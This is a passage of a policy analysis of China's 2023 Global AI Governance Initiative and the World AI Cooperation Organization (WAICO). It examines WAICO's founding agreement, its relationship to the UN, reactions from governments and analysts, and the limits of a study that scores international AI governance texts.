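**Joining and leaving.** Any state can apply, and the Council must approve its application. The agreement sets no criteria for membership, such as a minimum standard of AI safety or respect for human rights. A member must give at least a year's notice to leave and still owes any unpaid contributions.

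The agreement leaves the size of contributions to later financial regulations and does not specify the chairperson's powers. SESEC reported after the July signings that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

WAICO's planned functions keep some parts of the Initiative. The organization is meant to help with capacity-building, encourage an open-source ecosystem, and coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also meant to match countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them. This function is new since 2023 and could make WAICO partly a trade-promotion body for Chinese companies, though other members' companies could use it too.

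Safety gets less attention. One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks together, but its functions don't include testing models, inspecting developers or enforcing rules. It could still develop common safety standards through its coordination work. The agreement excludes military AI by limiting WAICO to civilian uses.

Meanwhile, China is making most of its specific offers in its own name. At the opening of WAIC on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system (Li, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). On the same day, Chinese government departments published a separate cooperation plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open source (Shanghai Municipal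 Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). China can do all of this whether or not WAICO starts work. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, researcher Veronika Blablová sees WAICO so far as mostly a container for activities that China was already carrying out with individual countries. The evidence up to November seems to support her view.

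### Does WAICO fit the UN clause?

In the last sentence of the Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO is an international institution, but it did not come out of UN discussions. China proposed it in Shanghai, organised the preparations and invited others to sign.

China responds that the two tracks support each other. The foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization "that follows the purposes of the UN Charter". A commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) called it "complementary, not contradictory". The agreement partly supports this account, since one of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN process, and SESEC lists support for the UN among its three work priorities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is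 not a UN body.

Critics focus on the organization's relationship to the UN. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* places it "alongside rather than within" the UN track, which had convened in Geneva two weeks earlier. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that China uses the language of multilateralism to justify "parallel institutions" under its own leadership. He thinks WAICO can matter without replacing the UN's forums, by making China's approach seem normal to its members, who then promote it in those forums.

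The reference to the UN Charter does little to settle this, since NATO's founding treaty also affirms the Charter's purposes and NATO is not part of the UN framework.

An organization can be independent and still belong to the UN framework. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own treaty, members and budget. But governments adopted its statute at a conference at UN headquarters, after debate in the General Assembly, and the agency has a formal agreement with the UN and reports to it every year. WAICO did not take that route, though it could still sign an agreement with the UN later, since cooperation with other international organizations is one of its functions.

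WAICO is not the institution that the Initiative's last sentence describes, but creating it did not break a promise. China had said only that it supported UN discussions, and it later supported the Panel and the Dialogue. However, Beijing no longer waited for the UN to agree on an institution before building one.

How well the two tracks fit will depend on what WAICO's members do at the UN. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Blablová expects it to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions there. China could present such coordination as the convergence the agreement promises, while Caster could cite it as what he warned about. Governments often form groups to agree on positions before UN meetings, so the practice would not be improper in itself. It would be harder to reconcile with the Initiative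 if WAICO's members settled the main questions in Shanghai and used the Global Dialogue to announce the result.

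## How governments and analysts have received it

Governments that like China's approach have mostly shown it by joining later projects, so it is hard to tell how many of them support the 2023 text itself. In September 2025, for instance, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation welcomed three Chinese-led projects on capacity-building. In diplomatic language, "welcome" is warmer than "note" but signals less commitment than "support". All three projects are narrower than the Initiative, and a government can welcome training courses without taking a position on sovereignty or supply chains.

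Around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, had taken part in workshops on the Initiative by mid-2025, according to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though China had not published the full list. Around 100 states had sent representatives to the Group of Friends, which deals only with capacity-building.

WAICO has drawn more open praise. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that he appreciated China's leadership in establishing it and that it could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). An unnamed Asian diplomat was more detached, telling Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", as quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World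 AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Guterres's speech in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Initiative its most prominent praise at the opening of WAIC on 17 July 2026. In the UN's text of his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (Guterres, 2026), he called Xi's launch of the Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO "its natural development". He also called China's open-source strategy an enormous global success.

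Other parts of the speech fit the Initiative less well. Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that the UN's Global Dialogue was that table. He said that human rights must be protected, but the Initiative does not use the term "human rights". He also said that humans must keep control over every life-and-death decision, which the Initiative does not require of armed forces. Xinhua quoted the "natural development" remark and the line about a seat at the table, but left out the sentence on human rights.

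Guterres made his remark as a guest at a Chinese conference. It is good evidence that he does not treat WAICO as a hostile project, but it does not show that other governments endorse the Initiative, because a UN Secretary-General does not speak for member states.

### The American position

Under President Joe Biden, the United States co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. It was therefore willing to back a Chinese proposal on AI, at least one that left out the Initiative's complaints about supply chains.

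Basu describes how Donald Trump's administration has been much more hostile to international rules on AI, whoever proposes them. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance put winning the AI race first and treated worries about safety as an obstacle. The diplomatic part of the administration's AI plan dealt only with countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In early 2026, the United States also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and a forum that helps countries improve their cybersecurity. At the UN's Global Dialogue that July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, TNW reported.

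Presidents Trump and Xi set out their positions on AI on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). But he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Xi urged the two countries to work together against AI security risks and keep humans in control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, but it described no specific safety mechanism.

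Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's and Xi's positions. The two leaders do differ, but mostly over global rules. The day after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it goes further than the Initiative, in which China asks countries only to be prudent about military AI.

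Washington therefore seems willing to discuss some of AI's dangers with Beijing directly while rejecting the multilateral approach that China proposed in 2023. In the week of the summit, it also tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which had given Chinese users a way around the export controls, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*.

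Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings, said two days before the leaders met that members had reached an important consensus on AI. Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, notes that Chen gave no details.

### Europe and India

China, India and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in February 2025 they endorsed the Paris summit statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. However, neither India nor any EU member has joined WAICO.

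At the Paris summit, the EU focused on regulation and China on equal rights to develop AI, according to *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a briefing from the National University of Singapore. The EU is thus closer to China than to the United States on whether AI needs international rules, but it differs much more from China on what those rules should protect. The EU took part in negotiating a binding AI convention at the Council of Europe, a separate and larger human rights organization, and that convention is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

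India's position is less clear. It belongs to BRICS, whose leaders issued their own statement on AI governance in July 2025, emphasising development and sovereignty much as China does. It also belongs to the "Friends Group" of countries that back the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, as Natorski records. So India does not seem to object to the development agenda itself. A more likely obstacle is that WAICO is a Chinese project based in Shanghai, and India is China's rival as well as its BRICS partner.

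### Why analysts think China did it

In *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (2024), Roberts, a researcher at Oxford, agrees with many other commentators that China presents itself as a champion of the Global South, but he disputes the common view that the Initiative came from a position of strength. He argues that Chinese officials had two worries by early 2023. The first was that Western states had led most of the existing work on AI principles, sometimes specifically to exclude China. The second was the release of ChatGPT, which had caught Beijing off guard. It threatened political stability, and it made AI governance a priority for world leaders, so China risked being shut out of talks that had become important.

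Roberts's account fits the timing well, since the Initiative came out just as Britain and the UN were starting their own processes. He lists UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, among the bodies that had published AI principles, but this example is weak because China belongs to UNESCO and its members adopted those principles together. The argument about exclusion works better for the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The account explains 2023 better than 2026, when Chinese open models were in use around the world and China could found its own organization.

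Roberts thinks China's conduct did not match its language of inclusion. China worked mainly through groups such as BRICS and the G77, a large coalition of developing countries, and refused to sign an agreement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. He also doubts that a gridlocked UN can handle many of the technical problems, and wants China and the West to work together in several institutions.

Days later, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a more favourable account in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024). Cai wrote that the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 carried the Initiative forward with "concrete strategies" for cooperation. Roberts had called the same declaration short and lacking in detail. Roberts's description fits the text better, since the declaration gives nobody a specific task.

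Basu, writing in May 2026, sees a shift in Chinese strategy. For years, Beijing gained influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and the technical standards that came with it. It now also tries to shape the rules and institutions directly. Basu says Beijing is confident because its AI has improved and because it expects its focus on development to appeal to poorer countries. The American withdrawal from international bodies has given Beijing more opportunity to exert influence.

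Basu doubts that this will bring full agreement with Beijing. He attributes the spread of controls on online information, in both democracies and autocracies, mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China. He expects developing countries to keep dealing with China, the EU and the United States at the same time. He also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed. That claim is now partly out of date, because dozens of them signed the WAICO agreement two months later. Signing shows more support than attending a seminar, but by early November only China had moved to ratify the agreement.

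In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see the main stakes as commercial. They argue that if other countries adopt China's regulatory standards, Chinese companies will export their models more easily, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices. That prospect gives Washington a reason to care about documents with no legal force. But these effects depend on governments turning broad principles into technical rules that favour Chinese products, and the Initiative contains no such rules.

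Other writers have concluded that governments should engage, including a 2025 editorial in *Nature* titled *China is leading the world on AI governance: other countries must engage*. Guey and colleagues cite the editorial among the sceptical comments on WAICO's unsettled details, such as who would pay and who would decide, so its call to engage came with reservations. Soon after the 2023 announcement, Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* had answered "Kind of!" to the question of whether there was room for collaboration.

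The case for engagement is probably strongest on safety. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and leading experts in both countries. They found shared concern about AI escaping human control, and they cite the Initiative's clause on testing by risk level as a sign of Chinese interest in cooperation. Because they chose the statements by hand and looked for ones that acknowledged such dangers, their collection shows that the concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is.

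### Sovereignty, human rights and who gets a say

The most serious objection to the Initiative is that its language on sovereignty protects governments from scrutiny. If foreign critics complain that a state uses AI to censor or watch its citizens, that state can reply that they are interfering in its internal affairs. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than to protect individual liberties, and wants international rules to reflect this. He adds that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, whatever country its users are in. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, likewise warns that China is extending its system of online censorship to AI.

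China's critics also accuse it of breaking its own principles. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that the Chinese government used AI to spread disinformation, including during Taiwan's election in January 2024. In the Initiative, China opposes that use of AI. Beijing could reply that the Initiative's clause on disinformation concerns other countries and that it regards Taiwan as part of China, but this would confirm the critics' worry about how China uses sovereignty.

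Defenders of China's approach reply that Western-led bodies leave most countries out, and there is good evidence for this. Natorski writes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI governance. The G7 code now has a Friends Group of 54 states and the EU, including Kenya, Laos, Nigeria and Vietnam. But the group began in 2024, after the G7 had written the code, so its newer members had not helped to draft the rules they were supporting. China likewise wrote the Initiative alone before inviting others to back it.

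The objection is about what the rules protect, while the reply is about who writes them. A body can be open to every state and still uphold human rights. UNESCO's members showed this in 2021, when they adopted a recommendation on AI ethics grounded in human rights. According to Natorski, Russia and Iran resisted strongly during the negotiations and defended a more sovereignty-based approach. Both have since signed the WAICO agreement. Basu points out that many developing countries also see value in human rights safeguards. The exclusion of poorer countries is therefore a good argument for wider membership, but not for leaving out human rights.

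Some critics overstate how state-centred the Initiative is. Natorski writes that it makes countries the only actors in international cooperation on AI, but in the text China also invites companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals to take part. He is more persuasive in his broader argument that governments consult companies and other groups in almost every AI forum, including the Western ones, but keep the final decisions for themselves. The Initiative gives those groups no vote either.

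### Scoring the Initiative against other texts

Guey and colleagues tried to measure these differences in June 2026. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They compared fifteen international AI texts and institutions, including the Initiative and the planned WAICO, using public documents. For each one they recorded:

- **Entry:** whether membership is open to all states, limited to a region, or dependent on shared values or technical capability, with some groups classed simply as clubs.
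- **Breadth:** how wide the membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body.
- **Development:** how much emphasis it puts on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, from 0 to 2.
- **Formalization:** one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, up to 5.

They also scored the emphasis on different principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

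orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result places a text on the side of sovereignty and development, and a negative one on the side of rights and safety.

| Text or institution | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| WAICO (as proposed) | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
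| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| G7 process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |

One study concludes that only the Initiative and WAICO combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. It argues that WAICO would fill a gap among existing institutions, because the Initiative is a statement and not an organization. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the study's sample made development a central goal.

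The finding about development seems solid, but the gap is less clear. Three of the principles in the index count as positive and only two as negative, so scores can run from −2 to +3. A text that fully emphasised all five would score +1, which is UNESCO's score, and would look tilted towards sovereignty although it neglected none of them. The Initiative's +1.5 could come from full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, with 0.5 for rights, so the index does not show that China ignored safety.

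UNESCO is also only half a point from the Initiative, with the same scores for breadth and development. That gap could disappear if another reader scored a single principle differently. The authors acknowledge that their scores rest on judgment and that they have not tested whether independent coders would agree. They also note that they chose the two axes themselves, sampled only fifteen of more than a hundred cases, and had to score WAICO on its stated plans.

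### How the predictions turned out

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO a month before the first states signed. The first, that its members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, was mostly right. Of the 37 signatories that SESEC lists by region, 34 are in Asia, Africa, or Latin America and the Caribbean, and the advanced economies that dominate the Western-led bodies have not signed. But some signatories also take part in Western-led work. Laos and Vietnam are in the G7's Friends Group, and Brazil has adopted the OECD's AI principles. The prediction was also fairly safe, because reports about which regions China had invited were already circulating when they made it.

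They also expected WAICO to set no political or values-based condition for membership, and the founding agreement contains none. But the Council decides on applications without set criteria, so members could still reject an applicant for political reasons.

The third prediction was that few WAICO members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which fifteen founding members set up in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values, and which later grew to 29 members. At least two states, Brazil and Serbia, belong to the partnership and have signed the WAICO agreement. The paper does not define "little" overlap, so two shared members probably do not refute the prediction. But the prediction was based on the idea that states would sort themselves onto "opposite sides of the field", and Brazil and Serbia have not done that. They appear to see no need to choose, much as Basu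 expected of developing countries in general.
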